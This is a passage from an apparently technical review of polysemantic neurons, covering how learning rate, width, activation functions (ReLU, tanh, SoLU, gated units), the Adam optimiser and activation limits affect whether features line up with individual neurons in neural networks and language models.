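Networks with 1,024 neurons all reached the same loss when trained at different learning rates (the size of each training step), but they had very different numbers of dedicated neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had one dedicated neuron each and five had two. The other four had neurons that were nearly dedicated. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the features, and Jermyn and colleagues could not work out what these neurons were computing. The networks had the same width and the same kind of data, so a shortage of neurons cannot explain the difference.

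The collision formula does not fit this network either. For 512 features and 1,024 neurons, it gives about 64 shared neurons, which would leave about 128 features without a neuron of their own. At the highest learning rate, the network had four such features.

The dedicated neurons had moderately negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had small positive biases. As in the autoencoder, a negative bias helps suppress interference. If the features have random directions of length 1 in the 64 input numbers, the interference from eight other features is typically about 0.2. In one trained network, the dedicated neurons responded to a feature only when its strength was above about 0.4.

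Jermyn and colleagues used this observation to steer training. They started all the biases near −1, so that no neuron fired. They also applied weight decay to the biases, because ReLU neurons that do not fire receive no training signal. The decay slowly moved the biases towards zero until neurons began to fire, and they switched it off for the second half of training. The networks then developed many dedicated neurons at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before.

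An L1 penalty on the neurons' outputs worked about as well at its best strength. This seems to conflict with the collision explanation, in which an L1 penalty helps to create polysemantic neurons. But in the network of Lecomte and colleagues, the penalty is also the only thing that aligns features with neurons. Collisions are the exception there, and most features get their own neuron when the layer is wide. In the network of Jermyn and colleagues, sharing a neuron is more likely to cause errors, because the ReLU prevents two features from using it with opposite signs and because features often occur together.

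Even the networks with the most dedicated neurons kept a small group of highly polysemantic ones. Networks with 32, 64 and 128 input dimensions had 33, 65 and about 130 of them, respectively. Together, these neurons slightly raised the output for each feature in proportion to its apparent strength. This is useful because a weak reading could be either interference or a real feature, so the best estimate is a little above zero. The correction is a linear function of the input, and a network can compute it with about as many neurons as input dimensions. These neurons respond to many features because their task involves all of them, rather than because of crowding or chance.

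A feature can benefit from having more than one neuron to itself. A single ReLU neuron allows one bend in the graph of the output against the feature's strength. A second dedicated neuron adds another bend, so the network can filter out weak readings and still reproduce strong ones accurately.

### More neurons and their cost

Jermyn and colleagues also varied the number of neurons from 16 to more than 1,000. The loss fell until neurons outnumbered features, then improved very little. The number of dedicated neurons kept rising, but their share of all neurons peaked at 512 neurons, or one per feature. That peak may partly reflect limited training time, because dedicated neurons were still appearing in the widest networks after the loss had levelled off, especially when some features were much rarer than others.

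Jermyn and colleagues then compared networks whose biases started negative, which had more dedicated neurons, with networks whose biases started near zero. With up to 128 neurons, the losses were indistinguishable. With 256 to 512 neurons, the networks with more dedicated neurons did slightly worse, and with more than 512 they did slightly better. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively concluded that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons. This fits the capacity-budget account, but that account explains which solution is best, not which one training reaches. At 1,024 neurons, ordinary training at a low learning rate still produced many polysemantic neurons.

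The results were less robust on a harder task, in which a network with 2,048 neurons had to output the absolute value of each feature. Networks with more dedicated neurons had a lower loss, so minimizing the loss should have favored them. Even so, starting with negative biases produced dedicated neurons reliably only when combined with a high learning rate or slower decay of the biases.

Even with two neurons for every feature, dedicated neurons became rare when the input contained too many features at once. Their share began to fall when about 16 features were present at a time, and almost none were left at about 128, twice the number of input dimensions. The neurons have to separate the features using only the 64 input numbers, which cannot be done accurately when too many features are present. In a transformer, the width of the residual stream could limit dedicated neurons in the MLP layer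 in the same way.

Each extra neuron in this network also adds 64 incoming weights, 512 outgoing weights and a bias, so going from 512 to 1,024 neurons doubles the number of parameters but reduces the loss very little. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce computation by keeping only a fixed random selection of the connections. Removing even a modest share of them raised the loss so much that fully connected layers reached a lower loss with the same amount of computation.

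### Separating the causes in trained models

These experiments confirm that neurons can be polysemantic even in a layer with enough neurons for every feature. Having too few neurons can still force features to share them, and Lecomte and colleagues present chance collisions as an additional cause. Both causes could operate in the same layer, with its width forcing some features to share neurons and its starting weights influencing which ones do.

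Rotation is another possible reason that features share neurons even when a layer has enough for all of them. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, also discuss redundancy caused by noise in training, such as dropout, which randomly switches neurons off. Storing a feature on several neurons can protect the network from this noise, but it leaves fewer neurons that each feature can have to itself.

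In principle, widening a layer could show whether features share neurons because of crowding or by chance. If features are independent and equally important, sharing caused by crowding should stop once there is a neuron for every feature, while chance sharing should decline only in inverse proportion to width. This test is hard to apply to a language model because the number of features is unknown. The features also differ in importance and frequency, so both kinds of sharing may decline gradually.

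Keeping the width fixed and changing the starting biases or the learning rate may be more informative. If the share of dedicated neurons changes while the loss stays the same, lack of room is not the whole explanation. Jermyn and colleagues showed this in their small network. For larger networks, Lecomte and colleagues call for measuring how much performance would be lost by avoiding polysemanticity. Shi and colleagues report in their 2026 survey that nobody has yet measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

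Some recent studies measure overlap between neurons in language models, but they do not settle the question. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30% of neurons in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, that were most active for each class in several datasets. For IMDB, a set of film reviews with two classes, the selections overlapped by more than 60%. The study treats this as a high degree of polysemanticity, whatever its cause. However, two random selections of 30% would share about 30% of their neurons. Positive and negative film reviews also share a subject and much of their language, so a neuron dedicated to "about films" would be among the most active for both classes.

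*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) separates the effect of a shared word from that of a shared meaning in models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, and finds that shared words explain more of the overlap between neurons. For example, a neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about both rivers and money looks polysemantic if the two meanings are counted as separate features, but it could be dedicated to a single feature, the word itself. Part of the measured overlap may therefore come from the choice of features to test, and adding neurons or changing the starting weights would not necessarily remove it.

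## Activation functions and the alignment of features with neurons

Adding neurons gives a network more dimensions in which to store features, but it doesn't make the features line up with the neuron axes. For features to line up, something in the architecture or training has to distinguish those axes from other directions. The activation function is the obvious candidate because it acts on each neuron separately.

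### Which rotations an activation function allows

Two layers with no activation function between them compute y = BAx. If R is a rotation and Rᵀ is the reverse rotation, then

(BRᵀ)(RA)x = BAx

so a network with the weights RA and BRᵀ gives exactly the same outputs. With an activation function σ between the layers, this replacement works in general only if rotating a vector and applying σ give the same result in either order.

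Rotating a layer's inputs before applying ReLU usually gives a different result from rotating after it. For example, rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the rotation turns into about (0.71, 0.71). Reordering the neurons gives the same result before or after ReLU. This is also true for tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. With tanh, changing signs before or after also gives the same result, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). For any other rotation, the order matters with both functions.

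In their paper on softmax linear units, Elhage and colleagues expect the activation function to create an incentive for features to align with neurons, but they think the benefits of superposition can outweigh this incentive. They so conclude only that the activation function makes alignment plausible.

The strength of the incentive to align features with neurons depends on what the network has to compute. A layer of ReLU neurons can bend its output only where some neuron's input crosses zero. Suppose f₁ is the strength of the feature "French", f₂ is the strength of "about law", and the network has to output max(f₁ − 0.5, 0). The output must bend at f₁ = 0.5, whatever the value of f₂. One neuron whose only input is f₁, with a bias of −0.5, does this exactly. A neuron that takes f₁ + f₂ as input puts the bend in the wrong place, and other neurons have to correct it. But if the task is to output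 |f₁ − f₂|, the natural choice is neurons that take the difference as input, so each responds to both features. The activation function therefore favours aligning neurons with the quantities the network needs to process nonlinearly, which may not be the features a researcher has in mind.

### Changing the function on the output

The simplest way to compare activation functions is to replace the ReLU in the autoencoder from *Toy Models of Superposition*. *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models* (Lad and Kostolansky, 2023), an informal study published as a blog post, tests five replacements. GELU and SiLU are smooth versions of ReLU. Sigmoid is S-shaped like tanh, but its outputs are between 0 and 1. SoLU, the softmax linear unit, makes the large values in a layer suppress the small ones.

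The features were again independent and uniform between 0 and 1. One set of networks compressed ten features of decreasing importance into five dimensions:

| Function on the output | How the network stored the features |
|---|---|
| ReLU | one dimension each for the most important features when features were common; opposite pairs when they were rare |
| GELU, SiLU | usually at most two features per dimension, one of them dominant |
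| Sigmoid | overlap in every dimension as soon as features were sometimes absent |
| Tanh | almost no overlap; only the most important features stored |
| SoLU | overlap among all features at every sparsity level |

ReLU also differed from its smooth relatives in a second set of experiments, with two features and one dimension. When features were present less than 10% of the time, the ReLU networks represented both features in the single dimension at almost any relative importance, while GELU and SiLU networks often still represented only one.

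All these networks apply the activation function only to the output, not the hidden layer, so the results show how features overlap but give little evidence about whether they align with neurons.

The results also depend heavily on how well each function suits the task. ReLU removes an interference reading of −0.5, but tanh only shrinks it to −0.46, so a tanh network gains little from storing features in opposite directions. Lad and Kostolansky similarly attribute the tanh result to the fact that its outputs can be negative while the targets never are. SoLU was designed for hidden neurons, and it is at a disadvantage here because it makes the reconstructed features compete with one another, even though they are independent. Its poor results therefore don't show how well it would work in a language model.

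Lad and Kostolansky's third set of networks had 200 equally important features and 20 dimensions. They report that the networks using sigmoid or SoLU packed nearly 20 features into each dimension, although there were only ten features per dimension. The usual measure adds up the squared lengths of the feature directions, so the figure probably reflects directions longer than 1.

### Tanh and ReLU on hidden neurons

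In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) compared tanh and ReLU as the hidden-layer activation in networks with one hidden layer. In the basic task, the inputs came from four clusters with random centres, and the network had to output 0 for two of the clusters and 1 for the other two. The output weights were fixed at 1 or −1, and only the weights into the hidden layer were trained. Training the output weights too made little difference.

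Both kinds of network learned the task, but the similarities between hidden vectors mostly matched the labels in tanh networks and matched the inputs more closely in ReLU networks. A linear classifier could recover groupings of the clusters that the network had never learned, such as the first and third against the second and fourth. This became easier during training in the ReLU networks and harder in the tanh networks.

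The proposed explanation starts from how a neuron's incoming weights w change in one training step:

Δw = Σᵢ εᵢ σ′(w · xᵢ) xᵢ

Here εᵢ is the network's error on input xᵢ multiplied by the neuron's output weight, and σ′ is the slope of the activation function, which scales each input's contribution. Suppose clusters A and B have the same label, and a neuron currently receives 2 from A and 0.5 from B. A ReLU has slope 1 at both values, so the neuron continues to respond more strongly to A. If B's value were negative, the ReLU's slope there would be 0, and the neuron would learn only from A. Tanh has a slope of about 0.07 at 2 and 0.79 at 0.5, so B contributes about eleven times as much as A, and the neuron's responses to the two clusters become more similar.

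The trained weights fit this account. All the tanh neurons came to respond to the difference between the labels. Some ReLU neurons did too, while others developed a preference for one cluster over another with the same label. In a version of the task with two labels per cluster, about half of the ReLU neurons responded mainly to a single cluster, and the tanh neurons did not.

Alleman and colleagues then changed the functions to find out which property mattered. A ReLU capped at 1, which is flat at both ends like tanh, gave almost the same results as tanh. Shifting a ReLU so that it was linear around zero had only a modest effect. The decisive property therefore seems to be whether the function is flat at both ends.

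The difference between tanh and ReLU networks also depends on the data. If no straight boundary separates the labels in the input, a single hidden layer cannot arrange its vectors by label, and the two functions give similar results. Noisier training inputs also made tanh networks behave more like ReLU networks. The difference persisted in networks with 5 or 10 hidden layers and in two image classifiers, including ResNet-18, although its size varied.

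Most of the measures in this study depend only on distances and angles, so rotating the hidden vectors would not change them. They show what information the layer keeps, but not whether that information lies on single neurons. The evidence on alignment comes from plots of individual neurons' weights, which suggest that ReLU tends to produce neurons dedicated to one cluster, while tanh gives many neurons the same feature, the label. These tanh neurons may be just as monosemantic as the ReLU ones, but the tanh layer represents fewer features.

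### Functions that treat all directions alike

George Bird tested the symmetry argument more directly by changing the axes along which the activation function acts. In the first of two studies, *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), Bird trained small autoencoders to reproduce handwritten digits and photographs. In one autoencoder, tanh acted along 48 chosen directions in a 24-dimensional layer instead of along the layer's coordinate axes.

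To measure alignment, Bird swept a cone around each plane through a pair of chosen directions and measured the share of hidden vectors inside the cone. After training, the vectors clustered around the chosen directions or midway between them, not around the ordinary coordinate axes. This is good evidence that neuron axes are special because the activation function acts on them, rather than because a computer stores the layer in those coordinates.

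The measured layer came before any activation function, so tanh cannot have created the clusters directly by squashing its inputs. It must have affected this layer through training, which adjusts earlier weights to suit later computation.

The second study removed the special directions altogether. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared ordinary tanh with a version that shrinks the length of the whole vector and leaves its direction unchanged:

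f(x) = tanh(|x|) x / |x|

Both versions of tanh turn (3, 0) into about (0.995, 0). Ordinary tanh turns (3, 1) into (0.995, 0.762), which changes the vector's angle to the first axis from 18 to 37 degrees. The direction-preserving version gives (0.945, 0.315), still at 18 degrees. Rotating the vector before or after applying this version gives the same result, which is not true of ReLU.

Bird trained five autoencoders with each version of tanh on CIFAR photographs and measured a layer with 18 dimensions. With ordinary tanh, the hidden vectors clustered tightly around certain directions, mostly the axes or the diagonals between them. With the other version, they spread out smoothly. A similar contrast appeared with Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero.

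The number of vectors close to the planes between pairs of axes rose from about 2,000 to 200,000 during training with ordinary tanh, but stayed near 2,000 with the direction-preserving version. Bird infers that the great majority of vectors had aligned. However, CIFAR has only 50,000 training images, so the larger figure must include many images more than once. A vector along one axis lies in 17 of these planes, so 200,000 matches could come from as few as 12,000 images. The difference between the functions is still large, but the share of images whose vectors aligned is uncertain.

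In deeper networks, the direction-preserving version also produced some clusters, but most of them did not lie along the axes. This fits the symmetry argument, since data can have clusters of their own regardless of the activation function.

Alignment did not improve performance in these autoencoders. When Bird standardised the CIFAR images before training, the direction-preserving tanh had the lower reconstruction error in every comparison. In comparisons without this step, it had the higher error in some of them. Bird treats these error measurements as preliminary and warns that any advantage may not carry over to transformers. *Isotropic Deep Learning* (2025), a position paper, argues more broadly for designing networks from functions that have no preferred directions.

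Both experiments measured where the vectors for whole images lie. A cluster along an axis may contain images of many kinds, so this alignment doesn't show that the neuron represents a single feature. In the first study, Bird did find neurons associated with one category, but the general result is about the geometry of hidden vectors.

### Alignment in the residual stream

No activation function acts on a transformer's residual stream, so by the symmetry argument, training should not favor the stream's coordinates over other directions. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that it does. Tim Dettmers had earlier shown that a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any others. In Elhage et al.'s own model, which had 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that sometimes exceeded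 6 in absolute value.

The team measured the preference by computing the kurtosis of the coordinates in a single token's vector. If features lie in random directions, each is spread over many coordinates, and the coordinates should look like draws from a normal distribution, with a kurtosis of about 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after the team randomly rotated the vectors, as expected if the large values belonged to particular coordinates.

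Three possible causes remained: normalisation, rounding errors and the training algorithm. LayerNorm, the standard normalisation in transformers, depends slightly on the choice of coordinates, but replacing it with a version that is independent of coordinates did not remove the large values. Rotating the whole trained model changed its loss by less than the variation between training runs, so rounding in the finished model was not the cause.

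Next, the team trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. When every layer used the same rotation, kurtosis was about 3 in the stream but still high in the coordinates in which the layers computed. When each layer had its own rotation, the high kurtosis almost disappeared everywhere. All these models performed as well as the original, which suggests that transformers do not need the alignment and that it is a by-product of training.

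That left the Adam optimiser as the main suspected cause. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Adam also divides each weight's change by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. For a gradient of (1, 0.1), plain gradient descent moves ten times as far along the first coordinate as along the second, while Adam's first step is about equal along both. Rotating the coordinates would therefore change Adam's path but not that of plain gradient descent.

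Elhage and colleagues could only tentatively attribute the alignment to Adam, because they had not trained a model without it. In the LessWrong post *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with and without Adam. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with gradient descent with momentum, which has no preferred coordinates. Adam reached the same loss in about a sixteenth as many steps, so few people would switch optimisers to avoid the effect. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the alignment in a small model, although the post does not explain how.

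High kurtosis shows that some coordinates have unusually large values, but not that each coordinate has a single meaning. The finding still complicates research on activation functions, because the optimiser could be part of the reason features in an MLP layer line up with neurons. Bird's first study avoided this problem by using gradient descent with momentum.

### Gated functions in current language models

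Most of these experiments use functions that take one number per neuron. Many current language models use gated functions, which take two. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe SwiGLU, which Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use. For a residual stream vector x after normalisation, a neuron's value is

a = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

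where SiLU(z) is z multiplied by sigmoid(z). Google's Gemma models use GeGLU, which replaces SiLU with GELU. Each neuron therefore reads two directions from the residual stream, and its value can be strongly positive or strongly negative. If the two readings are 3 and 2, the neuron's value is about 5.7. If they are 3 and −2, it is −5.7. If the gate reading is −3 and the other is 2, it is only −0.3.

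The neurons are still a privileged basis because the gate acts on each one separately. But positive and negative values are interchangeable, because flipping the signs of both w_in and the neuron's output weights leaves its effect unchanged, as Gerstner and Schütze note. Unlike a ReLU neuron, a gated neuron can therefore use positive values for one feature and negative values for another.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined neurons in Gemma 3 4B and found that strongly positive and strongly negative values were about equally common. For each sign, a neuron responded selectively to a single input direction. If w_gate and w_in are perpendicular and equally long, the neuron's most positive values come from inputs along w_gate + w_in and its most negative from inputs along w_gate − w_in. These two directions are also perpendicular, so they don't overlap.

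*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron whose positive and negative values have different meanings. Its most positive values occur on text about positive and negative quantities, including code with minus signs, and its most negative values occur on phrases about time, such as "for many years". The neuron is polysemantic if one counts both signs, but each sign may be dedicated to one feature. Anyone who looks only at the highest values would miss the neuron's response to phrases about time. It is unknown whether such pairs arise by chance, as the opposite-sign collisions do in the network of Lecomte and colleagues.

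Gerstner and Schütze studied the weights of 12 models and found many neurons whose gate and input directions seem to represent the same concept, even though they are nearly perpendicular. They suggest that such a neuron responds only when it detects the concept along both directions, which would reduce false positives from interference.

Some evidence suggests that gating helps neurons specialise. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) trained MLPs on artificial clustered data in which a different direction predicted the answer in each cluster. The networks learned both the clusters and the rule for each one, and those with SwiGLU or ReGLU (a gated ReLU) needed fewer examples than those with ReLU or GELU. A gated neuron suits this task because its gate can detect the cluster while its other input projection measures the predictive direction. However, needing fewer examples does not mean that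 a network has more dedicated neurons, and language is not so neatly clustered.

Neurons can still be useful units of analysis in models with gated activation functions. With an improved method for choosing neurons, Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 MLP neurons to reproduce almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for the correct verb form. They needed a similar number of features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's internal values into features. They attribute the small number of neurons to the privileged basis, but their comparison does not isolate the effect of gating. Isolating it would require comparing language models that differ only in whether their activation functions are gated, using a measure that counts positive and negative values separately.

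## Softmax linear units in language models

Anthropic made such a comparison in 2022, but tested a function of its own design instead of a gated one. The team trained pairs of language models with up to 50 billion parameters. One model in each pair used an ordinary activation function, and the other used the softmax linear unit (SoLU), which the team had designed to produce dedicated neurons. Elhage and colleagues compared neurons from the two models using blinded ratings.

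### From sigmoid to softmax

The ordinary models used GELU, which multiplies a neuron's value x by approximately sigmoid(1.7x). The result depends only on that neuron's own value. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with a softmax, which depends on every neuron in the layer:

SoLU(x) = x * softmax(x)

Here x is the vector of values for the whole layer, and * multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. For neuron i, this gives

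SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The fractions exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ) add up to 1, so one neuron can keep most of its value only if the others keep little of theirs.

Suppose a layer has four neurons and a feature lies entirely on the first, giving (4, 0, 0, 0). Since exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(0) is 1, the first neuron's fraction is 54.6/57.6, or 95%, and the output is (3.79, 0, 0, 0). If a feature is spread evenly and gives (1, 1, 1, 1), each fraction is ¼ and the output is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The concentrated feature loses 5% of its length and the spread one loses 75%. An evenly spread vector loses 75% at any length, including (2, 2, 2, 2), which is as long as (4, 0, 0, 0).

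In SoLU, large values also suppress small ones in the same vector, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). Elhage and colleagues expected both effects to push features onto single neurons.

In a full-sized MLP layer, neurons near zero also affect SoLU's output. If one of 4,096 neurons has the value 4 and the rest are at zero, the zeros add 4,095 to the softmax denominator, and SoLU reduces the 4 to about 0.05. A single active neuron needs a value of about 8.3 to keep half of it, unless the others are well below zero.

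### The cost and its repair

When SoLU was the only change, models performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and performance dropped more in larger models. Superposition would explain this drop, because shrinking the features that share neurons should make a model's predictions worse.

The team then added a LayerNorm directly after SoLU, hoping to fix problems with the scale of the values and with training, and the drop in performance disappeared. At every size tested from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, a SoLU model performed as well as an ordinary model whose size was within 5% of its own. Results on seven standard tests were similar overall, with SoLU somewhat better at arithmetic and somewhat worse at trivia questions. Training took less than 1% longer. The team had not tuned any training settings for SoLU, so the comparison probably doesn't overstate how well it performs.

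The repair also changed what SoLU does. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation:

LN(z) = (z − mean(z)) / sd(z)

(It then applies a learned scale and shift, which do not affect the argument.) Multiplying z by a positive number α multiplies both the mean and the standard deviation by α, so α cancels and LN(αz) = LN(z). The softmax denominator is a single positive number for the whole layer, and dividing by it is a multiplication of this kind. It therefore cancels as well:

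LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x * exp(x))

The later layers receive exactly what they would if each neuron applied x exp(x) by itself, without a softmax. The remaining effect comes from the steepness of this function, which turns 4 into 218 and 1 into 2.7, so a ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 80 to 1. LayerNorm adds a different form of competition, because one very large value raises the standard deviation, which shrinks all the others.

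The next table shows what this does to two features in a layer of four neurons. One lies on the first neuron, and the other is spread over the second and third.

| Features present | Before SoLU | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| Spread | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.37, 0.37, 0) | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |
| Both | (4, 1, 1, 0) | (3.58, 0.04, 0.04, 0) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.57, −0.60) |

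After SoLU, the concentrated feature is about seven times as long as the spread one. After LayerNorm, both vectors have length 2, so the spread feature has regained all its strength. When both features are present, the spread one nearly vanishes. The second and third neurons then differ from the fourth by only 0.03, compared with 2 when the spread feature is alone. (LayerNorm cannot restore (1, 1, 1, 1), because subtracting the mean leaves only zeros, but few features are likely to be spread so evenly over thousands of neurons.)

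With the LayerNorm, a network can still store features across many neurons, as long as those features are useful mainly when no concentrated feature is present. Elhage and colleagues now believe that at least part of the recovery in performance came from the superposition that the LayerNorm allows.

The cancellation also affects how to interpret the interpretability results, because evaluators looked at activations after SoLU but before LayerNorm, where the softmax denominator still changes the values. A network that used x exp(x) instead of SoLU would learn the same weights and make the same predictions, but the examples that activate a given neuron most strongly might differ. Some of the gain in ratings could therefore come from how SoLU scales the activations rather than from what the network has learned. The team did not rate neurons using x exp(x) activations.

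### The blinded test

The team drew 60 neurons from each of ten models, with one pair of models at each depth of 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. They drew another 60 from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, for a total of 660. The evaluators applied their 80% rule to each neuron's strongest firings.

In the models with 1 to 40 layers, the evaluators marked about 35% of the ordinary neurons and about 60% of the SoLU neurons as interpretable. The gap was similar at each size, and with 240 neurons of each kind, it is much too large to be due to chance. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which chance could easily produce. The sample is also too small to rule out a true gain of 25 points, so the benefit may have disappeared at this size or only shrunk.

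Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model represent more sophisticated concepts, which an evaluator is less likely to recognise in a minute or two. If so, the ratings of ordinary neurons should also have fallen, but they barely did. Another suggestion is that something about very deep models or their training weakens SoLU's effect. The larger models also applied the softmax and LayerNorm within groups of neurons instead of across the whole layer, to suit the hardware, but this had no substantial effect in informal checks.

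The model with LayerNorm alone scored about halfway between the ordinary and SoLU models. This suggests that about half the gain came from LayerNorm rather than the activation function, which would be surprising, because normalising after the activation function should partly undo the push towards single neurons. But with only 60 neurons, the true score could be close to that of either of the other models.

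All three evaluators marked about 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable, so the one who was strictest about ordinary neurons saw a gain of 40 points and the other two saw about 20. The strict evaluator paid more attention to weak firings, so their larger gain could mean that SoLU neurons respond more consistently even when they fire weakly. Weak firings on unrelated text may also have been harder to notice, because SoLU shrinks weak activations and the evaluators saw each firing in a shade of red that matched its strength.

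Elhage and colleagues also explored the SoLU models without a fixed procedure. In early layers, many neurons recognised words split into several tokens, or a word in one language. Separate neurons responded to "die" in German, in Dutch and in Afrikaans. A neuron in a middle layer responded to numbers only when they counted people. In late layers, some neurons helped to spell out words. One responded to "st" and made "rag" more likely to follow, as in "stragglers". The team had made almost no progress in understanding the first MLP layer of ordinary models, so these findings were a practical advance, although nobody measured the improvement.

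In one-layer models, a neuron affects the output directly, so checking its output weights is a better test of an interpretation than looking at examples. One neuron appeared to respond to base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed letters and digits. Its output weights raised the probability of mixed-case fragments and lowered that of common English words, as this interpretation predicts.

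### Features hidden in weak activations

If LayerNorm restores features spread across neurons, a neuron should look less consistent after LayerNorm than before it, especially when it fires weakly. Elhage and colleagues tested this by collecting examples across a neuron's whole range of activation. For neurons that seemed interpretable, many more examples failed to fit the interpretation after LayerNorm than before it.

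One member of the team then studied a single neuron that responded to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. The researcher sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and not blinded, and it covered only one neuron, although the team considered the effect too striking to be an artefact.

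Elhage and colleagues infer that SoLU creates two tiers of features. Some have their own neurons, which dominate the layer's activations when they fire. Others are spread across many neurons and have a large effect only when no feature with its own neuron is present. These spread-out features may be harder to study than they would be in an ordinary model, and anyone who looks only at SoLU's output could miss them and wrongly believe they understand the whole layer.

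They also treat the results as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition in language models, because performance recovered once LayerNorm let the network store features this way again. However, LayerNorm may also have helped by keeping the values on a manageable scale, which is why the team first added it. The experiment did not separate these two benefits, so it is unclear how much of the lost performance depended on superposition.

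### The turn to dictionary learning

In a note later added to the paper, the team explains why it is pessimistic about the ratings. It had hoped that neurons with a single meaning at high activation would usually have a single meaning overall. Further experiments made this seem less likely, at least when one tries to make strong activations consistent. SoLU is such an attempt, so strong activations are a poor basis for judging it.

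By October 2023, Anthropic had given up on preventing polysemantic neurons through architecture. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. Such a layer cannot combine neurons to represent extra features, but its neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain the result with a small example. Four equally common features, A to D, never occur together, and each determines a different next token. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off. If it fires only for A, the network predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise gives each of the other three tokens a probability of ⅓. Language models are trained on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. The average loss here is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires for both A and B, the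 network always gives two tokens a probability of ½ each, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or 0.69.

Both arrangements give a loss of 0.5 with squared error. This matters because the toy networks that separate features neatly, including those of Jermyn and colleagues, mostly minimise squared error. Bricken and colleagues conclude that architectural changes cannot make language models fully monosemantic.

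The example supports a narrower conclusion, because its network has too few neurons. With three neurons, each could fire for one feature and none would fire for D, so the loss would be zero without any polysemantic neurons. The example therefore shows that when neurons are scarce, limiting how many are active does not by itself prevent features from sharing neurons. It does not show what happens when a layer has very many neurons but only a few are active at once.

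As an alternative, Anthropic left the network as it was and broke its activations into features afterwards, an approach called dictionary learning. Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, and studied one that had learned 4,096 features. To avoid the weakness of the SoLU ratings, they divided the range of each neuron or feature into 11 intervals, from barely active to maximally active, and a blinded evaluator scored examples from across the range. A score above 8 meant "quite interpretable", and a score of 0 meant the evaluator could not guess what a neuron represented. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

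The test used neurons from an ordinary ReLU model, so it shows how much stricter this method is but not how SoLU neurons would have done. Ordinary neurons can still be useful for analysis. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons that carry a step of reasoning, such as getting from a city to its state, and changing these neurons' values changed the model's answer.

### Hard limits on active neurons

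No published study appears to have repeated the 2022 test. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that SoLU transformers remain uncommon. It cites this as a drawback of a 2023 method that graphs what makes a neuron fire, because the method works only on SoLU models. The method also fails on the more complex neurons in later layers. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported that using different activation functions raised the scores of GPT-4's explanations.

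More recent designs replace SoLU's gradual suppression with a fixed limit on the number of active values. A TopK function keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to exactly zero, so later rescaling cannot restore them.

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) applied TopK to the output of every layer except the last two in Llama-style models, keeping 64 of 1,024 or 2,048 values. This concerns the residual stream more than the MLP neurons, and gives the stream a privileged basis. Individual coordinates responded to a narrower range of tokens than in ordinary models. A narrow range is only loosely related to monosemanticity, since a coordinate dedicated to "about law" would respond to many different tokens.

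The limit also raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 9.33 to 11.63 in the largest models. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options each, fell from 64% to 33%, though Takahashi and colleagues describe test accuracy as largely unaffected.

The closest successor to SoLU, *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), directly limits how many MLP neurons can be active. Its five-layer models were trained on simple children's stories and had a 256-dimensional residual stream. The main model had very wide MLP layers, with 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight could be active on each token.

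As a test, GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 random neurons based on the examples that activated it most strongly, then used the description to predict whether the neuron was active in 20 new examples. The neuron was inactive in half of these, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per MLP layer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
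| Ordinary, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| At most eight neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

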